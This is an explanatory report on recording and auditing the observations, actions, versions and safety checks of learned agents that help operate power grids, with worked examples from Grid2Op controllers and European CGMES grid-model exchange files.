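# Provenance and auditability of AI agents' observations and actions in critical infrastructure

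## What must be recorded when a learned agent helps run a grid

Provenance is a record of the inputs, software and people that produced a piece of data. A system is auditable if someone who took no part in a decision can later reconstruct and check it. Both ideas are old in accounting and engineering, but they have become a practical problem in critical infrastructure because the companies that run power grids and other essential systems have begun to use learned agents. A learned agent is software that uses a trained model to choose actions, which it either takes or proposes in a running system. An engineer can read a conventional controller's rules in its code, but reading the numerical weights of a trained model explains little about any single decision. An investigator therefore depends on whatever records the agent and the systems around it left behind.

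### One switching decision

In a hypothetical case, high-voltage line A carries 960 amperes at 14:05 against a thermal limit of 1,000, a loading of 0.96. A learned agent proposes splitting a nearby substation in two by opening the coupler between its busbars, the conductors to which the substation's lines connect. This would shift some of line A's current to other paths through the network. The control-room staff accept the proposal at 14:08, and by 14:10 line A carries 850 amperes.

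Switching to change a grid's topology is an ordinary operation. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, point out that it needs only remotely controllable circuit breakers, which modern grids already have and which often survive tens of thousands of operations. PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, lists switching in its manual as a remedy for overloaded lines, according to *Sensitivity Factors based Transmission Network Topology Control for Violation Relief* (2019). A learned agent changes how operators search for solutions. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) describes staff who mostly looked for them by hand and then tested them in a simulation tool.

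Data pass through several stages between the grid and the agent. No record completely captures the grid's state, meaning its actual condition at that moment, because the state includes voltages and currents that no instrument measures. A sensor at the substation measures the current in line A and can record the raw reading with a time and a quality flag. The supervisory control system (SCADA) collects such readings from the whole network and can archive them as they arrived, with any gaps left unfilled. The state estimator, a program, then fits the readings to a mathematical model of the grid, fills in unmeasured values and rejects readings that conflict with the rest. Its record would hold the estimates, the rejected readings and the version of the grid model.

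Further software then selects and scales some of these values for the agent. The observation is the exact input the agent received after all the filtering, scaling and estimation. In grid research, it typically includes line loadings, switch positions and forecasts. The action is what the agent ordered or proposed, here opening the coupler, not what the equipment then did. At this step, it is useful to store the observation, the action and the agent's version together.

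A safety check usually follows the agent's choice of action or runs inside its search. The controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) simulates each candidate action for the next ten minutes and compares the results with doing nothing. The controller generates these data as it runs, so they are lost unless someone arranges to keep them. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) reports how often its safety layer blocked an action in simulation: on average 0.1 times per episode on one unfamiliar grid and 10 times on a larger one. A list of the commands that reached the equipment would omit the blocked actions, although an engineer could learn a good deal about the agent from ten vetoes in an episode.

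The minimum record of the staff's decision on an agent's proposal is a name, a time and a yes or no, but a reason is more useful. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, asked staff about proposed network layouts, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?", and turned the answers into constraints for the optimisation software. Asking the same question at each approval would record information that the staff had and the agent lacked.

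After approval, SCADA sends the command, the substation device acknowledges it, and the breaker reports its new position. Any of these three separate events can fail. The last record is the measured effect, the 850 amperes on line A, which enters the agent's next observation. For example, in the demonstration described in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), which builds on a method from game-playing programs, the software proposes actions, a person chooses, and the resulting state goes back to the software. The agent's trajectory is the time-ordered series of its observations and actions.

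A log is a time-ordered list of recorded events, such as the command at 14:08:12 and the breaker's report a second later. A provenance record links a result to the data, software version, agent and person that produced it. For the 14:08 command, it would identify the 14:05 observation, the agent's version, the grid model used in the safety check and the staff member who accepted it. An audit trail consists of logs and provenance records that are complete and protected enough for an outsider to check the decision. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) add in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that accountability requires documented paths for human override and clear boundaries of responsibility.

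### Why a log of commands is too little

Suppose line A recovers, but within the hour a neighbouring line, B, overloads and its protection disconnects it. B also has a limit of 1,000 amperes, and opening the coupler had moved about 100 amperes onto it. At least two explanations fit these events.

In one case, the meter on line B had frozen at 800 amperes while the line carried 920. The estimator had too few other nearby readings to detect the error. The agent expected line B to reach 900 amperes after the switching, but it reached 1,020.

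In the other case, the meter worked. B carried 880 amperes and rose to 980, just inside its limit. The observation also included a forecast that demand would rise enough to push B over the limit within half an hour. The agent proposed the split anyway, and the proposal passed a safety check that covered only the next ten minutes.

The command log is the same in both histories: 14:08:12, open coupler. Yet the first calls for a technician to repair a meter, and the second for engineers to withdraw a version of the agent and lengthen the check. The difficulty is easy to state in symbols. Let $s_t$ be the state at time $t$, $g$ the chain of measurement and processing, and $e_t$ the error that the chain introduces. Version $v$ of the agent applies a decision rule $\pi_v$, so that

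$$o_t = g(s_t) + e_t, \qquad a_t = \pi_v(o_t).$$

A command log records only the action $a_t$. The same action can result from a sound rule applied to a very inaccurate observation or a poor rule applied to an accurate one, so $a_t$ alone is not enough to tell which occurred.

If the grid operator (the company that runs the network) has also kept $o_t$ and $v$, an investigator can attempt a replay: run the recorded version on the recorded observation and see whether it gives the recorded action. A match confirms that this version, with this input, produced this command. It leaves open whether the input was true. For that the investigator needs a measurement of line B that did not pass through the same faulty meter, for instance from a protection device or a disturbance recorder. Other faults call for other records:

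| What went wrong | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A sensor or the estimator supplied a false value | The observation, beside an independent measurement from the same moment |
| The agent chose badly on a correct observation | The observation, the agent's version, and the alternatives it tried and rejected |
| The safety check used an outdated grid model | The inputs and result of the check, with the version of the model |
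| Staff approved without seeing a warning | What the screen displayed, and the time of approval |
| The breaker did not move | The acknowledgement, the reported position and the later current |

The agent's version deserves more attention than it usually gets, because learned agents can change often. In *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020) ran three training processes in parallel, updated them twice a week and chose the best model for use. They would have made about a dozen rounds of updates over the six weeks of their published test. If a log entry named only "the agent", an investigator would have to guess which model produced a given set point.

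### Numerical controllers and language-model agents

The agent of Diao and colleagues is a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in a simulator, a formula scores each result, and training adjusts the program's weights towards actions that score higher. Once trained, the agent takes in a few hundred numbers and, in under 20 milliseconds, returns voltage set points for five power plants. Each observation fits in one row of a database. Replaying a decision is fairly simple as long as the grid operator also keeps the weights and the surrounding software, and records any random choice the controller makes.

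A language-model agent works through text. Al-Refai and colleagues describe a loop in which the agent observes, reasons in intermediate steps, acts by calling tools such as simulators or databases, updates its memory and begins again. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Engineering* (Ghosh and Mittal, 2025) gives a chip-design example in which the agent writes code, runs a simulation, finds the fault in the output and revises the code until the design meets its specification. Each round feeds the next, so the observation at the tenth step includes much of what the agent wrote in the first nine. The record has to cover every tool call and every answer, or later steps can't be fully traced to what produced them.

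Replay is also weaker here. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partners, notes that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input need not give the same response. A replay may therefore fail only because the random draw came out differently. The agent's tool calls are firmer evidence of what happened than its written reasoning, which may be the kind of account Al-Refai and colleagues warn against, one that merely rationalises an outcome after the event.

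According to CISA, predictive machine-learning models typically run in the operational layers, close to the equipment, while language models typically run in business networks and use data exported from the operational layers. Deployments in 2026 mostly follow that division.

### Which agents advise and which act

Most of the systems that grid operators have deployed give advice. The best documented is GridOptions, which recommends same-day and next-day switching actions to control-room staff at the Dutch grid operator TenneT and is described by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues in *GridOptions Tool*. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls it one of the first AI-based tools in a control room and says the practice is still at an early stage. It is doubtful that GridOptions was a learned agent, at least in its early form, because *Graph Neural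 Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that it screened layouts with fast load-flow calculations, which rely on physics rather than training. Trained models may have been added since, as LF Energy (2026), an open-source foundation for energy software, lists "ML-driven topology optimisation" among TenneT's measures against congestion.

NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found network-optimisation tools partly developed and operational at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. That figure covers automated optimisation in general, so the number using learned agents could be far smaller. Such tools are usually designed to keep people in charge. Idaho National Laboratory's *Transmission Topology Optimization* describes tools that take estimated grid conditions, evaluate feasible switching actions and recommend a sequence to staff.

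Language-model agents give advice that affects the equipment less directly. At the US utility Duke Energy, agents from Amazon Web Services prepare data and run parts of the studies that precede a new connection to the grid. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that conventional software does the physical modelling and engineers make the final decisions. Amazon says the agents cut data preparation from about two weeks of manual work to hours. China Southern Power Grid (2026) says that an agent it exhibited in July 2026 wrote a planning report for a distribution network, with recommendations on the network's layout, in ten minutes. An error in such a study could still affect the grid months later if an engineer based a decision on the study.

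Agents that reroute power by themselves appear mainly in simulation. The 2026 Learning to Run a Power Network competition tested controllers on a simulated 118-node grid with unannounced line outages. Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered a controller with no learned decision rule, which completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios and ranked among the top five entries. Even in a setting designed for fast automatic control, a grid operator can get a competitive result without relying on an opaque trained model.

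The Jiangsu project of Diao and colleagues tested an agent on real grid snapshots but simulated the effects of its actions. In November 2019 the team installed its software in the control centre of a Chinese provincial grid company, where it exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes. A power-flow program calculated what each of the agent's set points would have done. The agent gave valid controls for 99.41% of the operating snapshots and fully resolved the voltage violations in 1,014 of the 1,019 snapshots that had them. A pilot that would send the agent's commands to capacitors and reactors in a small zone was under way in late 2020, but there is no public evidence of how it ended.

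The clearest case of action on live equipment comes from Switzerland. Swissgrid (2026), the national grid operator, has a tool called the Optimizer that decides how much control energy (reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance) the system needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them "fully automatically". Staff now check the results regularly instead of approving commands beforehand, and their checks can be only as good as the records the tool leaves. Swissgrid calls the Optimizer an AI tool, but it is unclear whether it is a learned agent. Forecasting the need for energy suggests a trained model, while conventional optimisation is well suited to picking the cheapest offers.

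A second candidate is much larger and less clear. Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) reports that since July an AI platform has handled forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading for a 10-gigawatt hydropower, wind and solar base in Sichuan. Dispatch could mean a plan that staff sign or a command sent straight to the turbines. The state news agency does not say who approves the platform's commands or what record the platform keeps. None of these accounts documents a learned agent that switches live transmission lines without human approval.

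### Five questions for every case

Advice and direct control differ in how fast an error reaches the equipment, but an investigator has to ask the same things about both.

1. What did the agent observe? The answer is the exact input, which can differ from the archived sensor readings.
2. What did the agent order or propose, and what did the equipment then do?
3. Which version acted? This covers the agent's weights and also the grid model and the safety check around it.
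4. Who holds the record? If only the supplier can store or read it, the grid operator lacks vendor independence: it cannot keep, read and check the record without the supplier's help.
5. How can an outsider check it? Replay is one way and comparison with an independent measurement is another. Both fail if someone could have altered the record without leaving a trace.

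## A reinforcement-learning controller that reroutes power

A switching controller trained by reinforcement learning is about the easiest learned agent to record completely. At each step it receives a fixed-length list of numbers and picks one action from a fixed set, so a database can store both. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) compares 26 automated approaches, most of them learned controllers. Nearly all run in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid operator RTE. No controller in the studies described here operated a real breaker.

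### Grid2Op and its contests

*Design and implementation of an environment for Learning to Run a Power Network* (Lerousseau, 2018) describes PyPowNet, a simulator that preceded Grid2Op. Lerousseau had no data pairing grid problems with the control-room staff's responses, from which a controller could have learned. RTE recorded every action its staff took but did not properly document their reasons, and many of the actions anticipated problems that had not yet occurred. The log therefore had too little information for training, as it would for an investigator. Lerousseau used reinforcement learning instead, because a simulator can generate as much experience as training needs.

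RTE used PyPowNet for the first Learning to Run a Power Network contest in 2019 and Grid2Op for the later ones. The first contest's grid had 14 substations. In 2020 the organisers moved to a grid with 36 substations, about a third of a standard 118-node test grid. Later that year they added an opponent, a program that disconnects lines without warning. The 2021 contest also scored controllers on whether they raised an alarm before failing and named the right part of the grid.

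An episode runs through one scenario, a prepared series of demand and generation values in five-minute steps. At each step the simulator calculates the power flows and passes an observation to the controller, which acts or does nothing. The simulator applies any action and moves to the next step. In the tests in *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023), a full episode lasted 2,006 steps, or about seven days. A line that stayed overloaded for three consecutive steps disconnected, and its current moved to other lines. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues, 2020) lists four events that end an episode at once: some demand goes unserved, a generator loses its connection, part of the grid is cut off from the rest, or the power-flow calculation finds no solution.

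The simulation is much simpler than a control room. Subramanian and colleagues modelled only steady flows, without the fast dynamics that follow a fault. Their controller sets a substation's final layout in one action, whereas real staff need a series of breaker operations, so one entry in the simulated record would correspond to several commands in a SCADA log. The observations also come directly from the simulator's calculations, so these studies include no faults like a frozen meter. In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) add that real grids are larger, contain more kinds of equipment and change often. Subramanian and colleagues meant their controller to suggest actions to staff, and they call it undesirable to give an algorithm responsibility for critical infrastructure.

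### What the controller observes and what it may switch

The most important value in an observation is the loading of each line, written $\rho$. While the highest loading on the grid stays below 0.9, Lehna and colleagues' controller follows fixed rules. It reconnects lines that have dropped out. If the highest loading falls below 0.8, it also returns altered substations to their original layout whenever a simulation shows that this would be better. When the highest loading is above 0.9, the controller's neural network receives 1,221 values. Readers can check this count using the list of fields in the study's appendix and the size of the grid, which has 22 generators, 37 loads, 59 lines and 36 substations.

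| Contents of the observation | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Month, day, weekday, hour and minute | 5 |
| Active power, reactive power and voltage of each generator | 22 × 3 = 66 |
| The same three values for each load | 37 × 3 = 111 |
| Active power, reactive power, voltage and current at both ends of each line | 59 × 8 = 472 |
| Loading of each line, whether it is connected, and how long it has been overloaded | 59 × 3 = 177 |
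| Topology: the busbar to which each generator, load and line end connects | 22 + 37 + 118 = 177 |
| Waiting time before each line or substation can be switched again | 59 + 36 = 95 |
| Start and duration of the next maintenance on each line | 59 × 2 = 118 |
| Total | 1,221 |

(Active power does useful work, while reactive power flows back and forth and affects the voltage.) The recount shows two errors in the paper. The appendix labels the load voltages with the variable name for generator voltages, and a caption lists 35 substations. The total is 1,221 only if the fields include load voltages and there are 36 substations. Anyone can find both errors because the study publishes the total as well as the fields.

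In Grid2Op, a controller can connect or disconnect a line, assign equipment in a substation to either of two busbars, or change the output of generators. This grid has 59 line actions, 66,918 busbar actions and 80 generation adjustments. More than 97.9% of the busbar actions are at substation 16, because so many lines meet there.

A controller can't easily learn to choose among 66,918 options. A Huawei team, whose entry is known as Binbinchen, took second place in one track of the 2020 contest with a much shorter list. Whenever the grid came under stress, the team's software simulated every busbar action and recorded the best one. After many scenarios, the team selected the 208 actions that had most often been the best. Lehna and colleagues added 300 actions that keep the grid stable even if another line fails, for a total of 508. Their network assigns each action a probability, and the surrounding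 software goes through them from most to least probable until it finds a suitable one.

### The full record of one decision

The table shows what a complete record of a decision on the 36-substation grid could contain. The sizes follow Lehna and colleagues, and the electrical values are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry for 09:40 |
|---|---|
| Raw snapshot | All 1,429 values the simulator offers, unscaled. Line 31 carries 480 amperes against a limit of 500, a loading of 0.96 |
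| Filtered observation | The 1,221 scaled values that entered the network |
| Versions | Identifiers of the weights, preprocessing, action list, grid model and simulator |
| Candidate actions simulated | No. 41: highest loading on the grid 1.03, rejected. No. 137: highest loading 0.88, accepted |
| Action chosen | No. 137: split substation 16, with the busbar assigned to each line, load and generator |
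| Check result | Passed for the loss of any one of ten listed lines; worst loading 0.97 |
| Measured effect | At 09:45, line 31 carries 425 amperes; highest loading on the grid 0.91 |

The simulation predicted a highest loading of 0.88, and the next snapshot showed 0.91. Such gaps are normal because Grid2Op simulates a candidate action using forecasts of demand and generation. Both numbers are worth storing. If the gap widens over several weeks, engineers should suspect the forecasts or the grid model before the neural network's weights.

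The record also has to list the network's preferred action separately from the action applied to the grid. De Jong and colleagues tested a network that executed its own predictions and found that a single bad action occasionally made it fail to complete the day. They then added a check that simulated each predicted action and replaced it with "do nothing" if it would push the highest loading above both its current value and 1.0. The share of days completed without line outages rose from 96.27% to 98.95%.

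A check result means little without the list of failures it covered. Grid operators commonly require N-1 security, which means that the grid must survive the loss of any single component. For each candidate action $i$, Lehna and colleagues' rule-based agent simulates the loss of each line $l$ in a chosen set $S$ and notes the highest loading anywhere on the grid. It then picks the action whose worst case is mildest:

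$$i^* = \arg\min_i \; \max_{l \in S} \; \hat{\rho}^{(i,l)}_{\max}$$

How much a pass shows depends on $S$. De Jong and colleagues use a similar rule on the 14-substation grid, but they leave out several lines whose loss made that grid almost impossible to operate. Leaving them out is sensible for choosing actions, but in an audit, "passed" would then give no information about the most dangerous outages, so the record should name the lines tested.

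The record should also include observations from steps when the controller takes no action. Without them, nobody can later examine the cases in which it should have acted but didn't.

### How much storage this takes

At 4 bytes a value, one observation of 1,221 values takes 4,884 bytes. A day has 288 five-minute steps, so

$$1{,}221 \times 4 \times 288 = 1{,}406{,}592 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 1.4 megabytes a day and 513 megabytes a year. Storing the raw snapshots as well adds a further 1.6 megabytes a day.

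Storing a full simulated observation for each of the 508 candidate actions would take 2.5 megabytes per decision, more than a whole day of ordinary observations. Keeping just the 59 simulated line loadings for each action reduces that to 120 kilobytes, and keeping only the highest loading reduces it to 2 kilobytes. Keeping all 59 loadings seems the best choice, because an investigator could then see which line's loading ruled out each action. The layer sizes that Lehna and colleagues publish imply about 2.1 million weights, so storing each version of the network would take only 8.6 megabytes.

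Even on a national grid, the cost of disks would not be a reasonable excuse for failing to keep the observations of a controller like this one. Lerousseau puts RTE's network at more than 6,500 nodes, 3,000 generating units and 10,000 lines. Recording the same fields for a grid of that size would take a little over 200 megabytes a day, excluding the loads. An ordinary laptop could store several years of these records.

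### What a version number has to cover

To establish which version of the controller acted, an investigator needs a single identifier that covers the weights, preprocessing, action list, grid model and simulator. The name of the weights file is not enough, because the neural network's output has no meaning without the software that prepares its input and processes its output.

The network outputs only a position in the action list, such as 137. Suppose engineers number the actions in the order the rule-based agents try them. The original Binbinchen agent starts with 62 actions chosen for grids under attack and continues with 146 ordinary ones, so number 137 is the 75th ordinary action. Lehna and colleagues' extended agent tries its 300 new actions first, so number 137 is now a new action and the old one has become number 437. A log that contains only "action 137" would send an investigator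 to the wrong layout, quite possibly at the wrong substation.

Other lists can shift in the same way. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard test tasks built on Grid2Op, ranks sampled actions by how long each keeps the simulated grid running, then gives the controller the first 50, 209 or more. Lengthening the list doesn't change the numbers of the actions already on it, but rerunning the ranking on new samples could reorder all of them.

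Even the full definition of an action may not be enough to show which layout it produced. Grid2Op has "set" actions, which put a substation into a stated layout, and "change" actions, which move the named equipment to whichever busbar it is not on now. Applying the same change action twice therefore restores the original layout. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the action lists of Binbinchen and of Lehna and colleagues both include change actions, so the record should store the resulting layout alongside the action's number.

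Preprocessing can alter the input without leaving any trace in the weights. A common method scales each value $X$ to lie between 0 and 1:

$$X_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{X - X_{\min}}{X_{\max} - X_{\min}}$$

Researchers often estimate the two bounds from simulation runs. With bounds of 0 and 600 amperes, a current of 480 amperes is scaled to 0.80. If engineers later raise the upper bound to 750 without retraining the controller, the same current is scaled to 0.64, and the controller will respond as it would have to 384 amperes under the old bounds. An investigator who finds 0.80 in the archive needs the bounds in force that day to tell whether it meant 480 amperes or 600.

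The grid model matters because a line's loading is its current divided by the thermal limit given in the model. Subramanian and colleagues changed some of the limits on their test grid to make it more realistic. A current of 430 amperes is a loading of 0.96 on a line with a limit of 450, which would activate a controller with their threshold of 0.95, but a loading of 0.86 on a line with a limit of 500, which would not. On a live grid, companies also exchange and update these models, so the one in use may have come from another company.

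Van der Sar and colleagues count 66,810 busbar actions on the same grid where Lehna and colleagues count 66,918, and suggest that different versions of the simulator, Grid2Op, may explain such discrepancies. A more serious case is the Binbinchen controller, which scored 52.42 on the contest's original data, on a scale where 0 matches a controller that does nothing and 80 means completing every scenario. Under Grid2Op 1.7.1, it performed poorly with all thirty random seeds that Lehna and colleagues tried, and they left it out of their comparison. They did not isolate the cause, but the case shows that a controller's published score may not hold after a software update.

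Replacing a test grid can break a controller. The 14-substation grid that de Jong and colleagues used is now deprecated, and they direct researchers to a successor. The survey lists five generators and 150 busbar actions for the old grid, and six generators and 178 actions for the new one. With Subramanian and colleagues' choice of fields, the extra generator lengthens the observation from 324 values to 328, which a network with 324 inputs cannot accept. This failure is obvious, whereas a changed bound or a reordered list is harder to notice because the controller still produces an answer that looks normal.

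Small settings need versioning too. Lehna and colleagues' paper gives their learned agent a loading threshold of 0.9. The survey lists 0.9 for training and, from the published code, 0.95 for the final agent. At a loading of 0.92, the agent would behave differently under the two thresholds, and an auditor could tell which applied only from the configuration that ran.

A practical solution is a manifest, a short file that lists every component with its cryptographic fingerprint. The fingerprint is a value computed from the component's contents, and it changes if anyone alters them. The record of each decision then needs to include only the manifest's identifier.

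### Replaying a decision

The simple rule $a_t = \pi_v(o_t)$ leaves out several things that real controllers use. A fuller version is

$$a_t = \pi_v(o_t, h_t, f_t, z_t),$$

where $h_t$ is whatever the controller remembers from earlier steps, $f_t$ is the forecast used to simulate candidates, and $z_t$ is any random draw. A replay has to restore all of them. For the decision at 09:40, an engineer would proceed as follows.

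1. Find the manifest and confirm that each component matches its fingerprint.
2. Install the recorded simulator and grid model on a separate computer.
3. Run the recorded preprocessing on the raw snapshot and compare the result with the stored observation. A difference here places the fault before the network.
4. Restore the memory, the forecast and the random state.
5. Run the network and compare all 508 probabilities with the stored ones.
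6. Repeat the candidate simulations and the safety check, and compare the loadings.
7. Compare the final action by its layout, not its number.

A match shows what this version does with these inputs, but it doesn't prove that the snapshot was accurate, that the action was wise, or that this version was running at 09:40. Another version might well have chosen the same action, because controllers often repeat a few actions. In a run that Lehna and colleagues examined, the original rule-based agent took more than 80% of its actions at five substations. De Jong and colleagues likewise found that a few actions dominated. Matching all 508 probabilities is much stronger evidence than matching only the chosen action, and storing them takes about 2 kilobytes per decision. Even then, someone who had all the software could have fabricated a consistent record afterwards.

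A failed replay is harder to interpret, because a genuine record can fail for several reasons. The simplest is randomness. Subramanian and colleagues' controller draws its action from a set of probabilities, and they ran it between 14 and 40 times on each of 1,000 scenarios because the same scenario could lead to different episodes. Their headline figure of 965 is the number of scenarios in which at least one run succeeded. That measure suits a tool that offers suggestions to staff, but an investigator can't use it to work out how often a single run would fail. If the record contains the random seed and the number of draws already made, the engineer can reproduce the choice exactly. Otherwise the engineer can replay the decision many times. An action with a probability of 0.3 should appear about 300 times in 1,000 replays, so a mismatch on the first attempt is very weak evidence that the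 record is false.

The simulated environment has its own random seeds. Lehna and colleagues' learned agent scored from 41.82 to 58.69 on the same 24 scenarios, depending on the environment's seed. An engineer needs that seed to rerun a whole episode, but not to replay one decision from a stored observation.

Missing inputs are a subtler cause. De Jong and colleagues trained a network to imitate two rule-based agents that simulated candidate actions before choosing one. Even after extensive tuning, the network was only about 80% accurate. On a sample of 2,500 cases, it was right 93% of the time when the most similar other case had the same correct action, and 44% of the time when it did not. The researchers suspect this is because the rule-based agents used forecasts in their simulations, but the recorded features left them out, so two nearly identical observations could call for different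 actions. They did not test this by adding the forecasts, and infrequent actions also lowered the accuracy. If they are right, the dataset records the agents' actions but omits some of the information that determined them, and a replay from the same features would have the same problem.

Hidden memory has a similar effect. *Adversarial Resilience Learning* (Fischer, Memmen and colleagues, 2018) models an agent as a function that takes its inputs and current internal state and returns an action and a new internal state. One winner of a 2020 contest gave its network a history of earlier grid states so it could detect rising or falling values. An engineer can rebuild such a history if the grid operator has stored every five-minute step. If a network instead carries its own internal state from step to step, the record has to include that state, or the engineer must replay everything since the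 last restart.

Numerical differences remain even after all this, because processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits of a result. These changes usually go unnoticed, but they can alter the agent's action. If two actions have probabilities of 0.3120001 and 0.3119999, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, and a loading that moves from 0.8999999 to 0.9000001 turns "do nothing" into a switching action. Lehna and colleagues saw one of their rule-based agents switch erratically during a simulated July week and thought the loading might have been hovering around its threshold. An engineer should therefore fix a tolerance for the comparison before starting the replay, because a tolerance chosen after a mismatch could be made wide enough to excuse it.

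### What researchers have documented

Published research often omits details more basic than seeds and rounding. Van der Sar and colleagues found that some authors had not documented which parts of the observation their controllers received. They checked public code, and if they still could not tell, they left the solution out of their comparison of observations. They also report that descriptions of scaling are often incomplete and that some authors did not state the reward formula used in training. To their knowledge, none of the winners of the 2021 contest wrote a paper, although the contest's theme was trust between the controller and the operator. Marchesini and colleagues complain that many of the contest entries used their own inputs and short action lists without enough evidence for those choices.

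The contest teams were trying to win and were not required to keep an audit trail. But even though the grids were small, the software was open and the competitions were public, specialists could not always establish what a controller had observed. A grid operator that buys a closed product should expect more difficulty unless its contract requires the vendor to provide these details.

One remedy is software that documents experiments automatically. *ANALYSE* (Wolgast, Nieße and colleagues, 2023) presents a software suite in which agents learn to attack a simulated energy system so that researchers can find its weak points. Its training framework, palaestrAI, starts each experiment from a run document, a text file that names the learning algorithm, the environment, and the agent's sensors, controls and objective. The framework stores this file for every experiment. Wolgast and colleagues claim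 that the same run document will produce the same result on different installations of palaestrAI.

The automatic storage is an improvement, because a file that lists the agent's sensors would have answered the question that the survey left open in some cases. The claim of identical results is much stronger, and the paper reports no repeated run to support it. Its simplified sample document lists the training phases, agents and number of episodes, but not a random seed or the simulator versions. Full run documents may include both. The design of ANALYSE is another reason for doubt. It couples a grid simulator to a communications simulator that sends real network traffic between software containers, so small differences in timing could change what an agent observes.

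The claim would be easy to test. A researcher could run one document twice on the same computer and once on another, then compare the agents' observations and actions step by step. If the runs matched on the first computer but differed on the second, that would suggest the hardware or software versions were responsible. If the first two runs differed, that would suggest uncontrolled randomness or timing. The researcher could then update one library and run the document again to find out whether the file specifies exact software versions or only names the software.

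Fischer and colleagues define an experiment's data as the initial set-up and every later state, input and output. A run document covers the set-up, and the rest has to come from palaestrAI's logs. Even a perfect run document can restart only a simulation. Nobody can return a live grid to its condition at 09:40, so an engineer replaying a real decision has to rely on the stored observation and the grid model in use at the time.

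## Grid models exchanged between European operators

The model behind a safety check often has to include neighbouring grids, because current flows along every available path, including those that cross borders. Each of Europe's transmission operators therefore models its own network and sends the files to others, who combine them. These files are exchanged records, meaning data that one organisation sends to another in an agreed format. Their headers list the author, version and sources, which are often missing from the records of learned agents.

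### The shared model and its files

The Common Information Model (CIM) is a standard way of describing a power system. *Grid Modelling Annex 1* (2024), from Britain's energy regulator Ofgem, describes it as a common structure for utilities' data, including grid models. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it in the IEC 61970 family of standards. CIM defines classes such as line segment, breaker and generating unit, with their properties and the connections between them. Every object has a persistent identifier, so software can recognise the same line in files from different years even if somebody has renamed it.

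Few exchanges need all of CIM, so engineers define profiles, each of which selects the parts needed for one purpose. ENTSO-E's *Common Grid Model Exchange Standard (CGMES)* (2014), from the association of European transmission operators, has nine. Four of them matter most here:

| File | Contents | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Lines, transformers, breakers and other hardware | Seldom, and the operator can send only the differences |
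| Steady-state hypothesis | Operating assumptions, such as switch positions and expected demand | The operator sends it in full each time |
| Topology | Which equipment is electrically connected, given the switch positions | Software calculates it if the model includes individual breakers |
| State variables | The solved result, including voltages | The operator sends it in full each time |

The other five cover the boundary between networks (two profiles), dynamic behaviour, diagrams and geographical location.

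Separating inputs from results helps an auditor. The standard treats the equipment and the operating assumptions as sufficient input for a power-flow calculation, so anyone with those two files can run the calculation in their own software and compare the answer with the sender's, without relying on the sender's software vendor.

The 2014 document describes CGMES 2.4. Version 3.0 followed in 2021 as an international standard, but the process that builds Europe's common grid model still used version 2.4 in October 2024, according to ENTSO-E's *Metadata for Dataset and Distribution Specification* (2024).

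### How the models become one

Every object in a CGMES exchange belongs to exactly one model authority set, the part of the common model for which one organisation is responsible. An operator's set can't refer directly to objects in another operator's set. Instead, both sets refer to boundary points, which the neighbouring operators agree on and ENTSO-E manages. A boundary point may lie on a cross-border line or inside a substation.

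Until the models are joined, each operator represents the power crossing the border as an injection, an amount entering or leaving its network at the boundary point. The merging then takes five steps:

1. The software imports the boundary set and each operator's files.
2. It sets the injections to zero wherever two networks now connect.
3. It calculates the power flow for the combined grid.
4. The user corrects the combined model if necessary and repeats the calculation.
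5. The software exports each operator's files, the boundary files and a single file of state variables.

The second step removes some useful evidence. Suppose one operator expects to export 500 megawatts over a line and its neighbour expects to import 460. Apart from small losses, the figures should agree, so at least one forecast must be wrong. In the combined model, a calculated flow replaces both figures, so an investigator would need the original files to see the disagreement.

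The fourth step makes authorship harder to trace because the exported files include any changes made during merging, with each change placed in the set its object belongs to. A file from the merged package may therefore contain values that the responsible operator never entered. ENTSO-E also leaves the authority set undefined in the header of the combined state-variables file, so that header alone does not identify who produced the solution.

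### What the file header records

IEC's *Energy management system application program interface (EMS-API)* (2016), which defines the file format, requires a header. Most of the definitions below come from an earlier edition of ENTSO-E's *Metadata and Document Header Data Exchange Specification*. The 2024 edition includes a sample header for a file from Elia, Belgium's transmission operator.

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
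|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A long code beginning 062cf28e | Identifies the model data, and changes only when the data change |
| Created | 20 April 2021, 13:02:42 UTC | When the software wrote the file |
| Scenario time | 10 March 2023, 00:30 UTC | The moment that the model represents |
| Version | 001 | A readable counterpart to the identifier |
| Modelling authority set | Elia, operational planning | The organisation and role responsible for the model |
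| Profiles | Equipment core and equipment operation | The rules that the contents follow |
| Depends on | A code beginning cc7a2f34 | Another file needed to interpret this one |
| Supersedes | Absent from this sample | The earlier file or files that this one replaces |

A person who saw only the scenario time might make the common mistake of taking the contents for measurements from March 2023. The creation time shows that they were assumptions made almost two years earlier.

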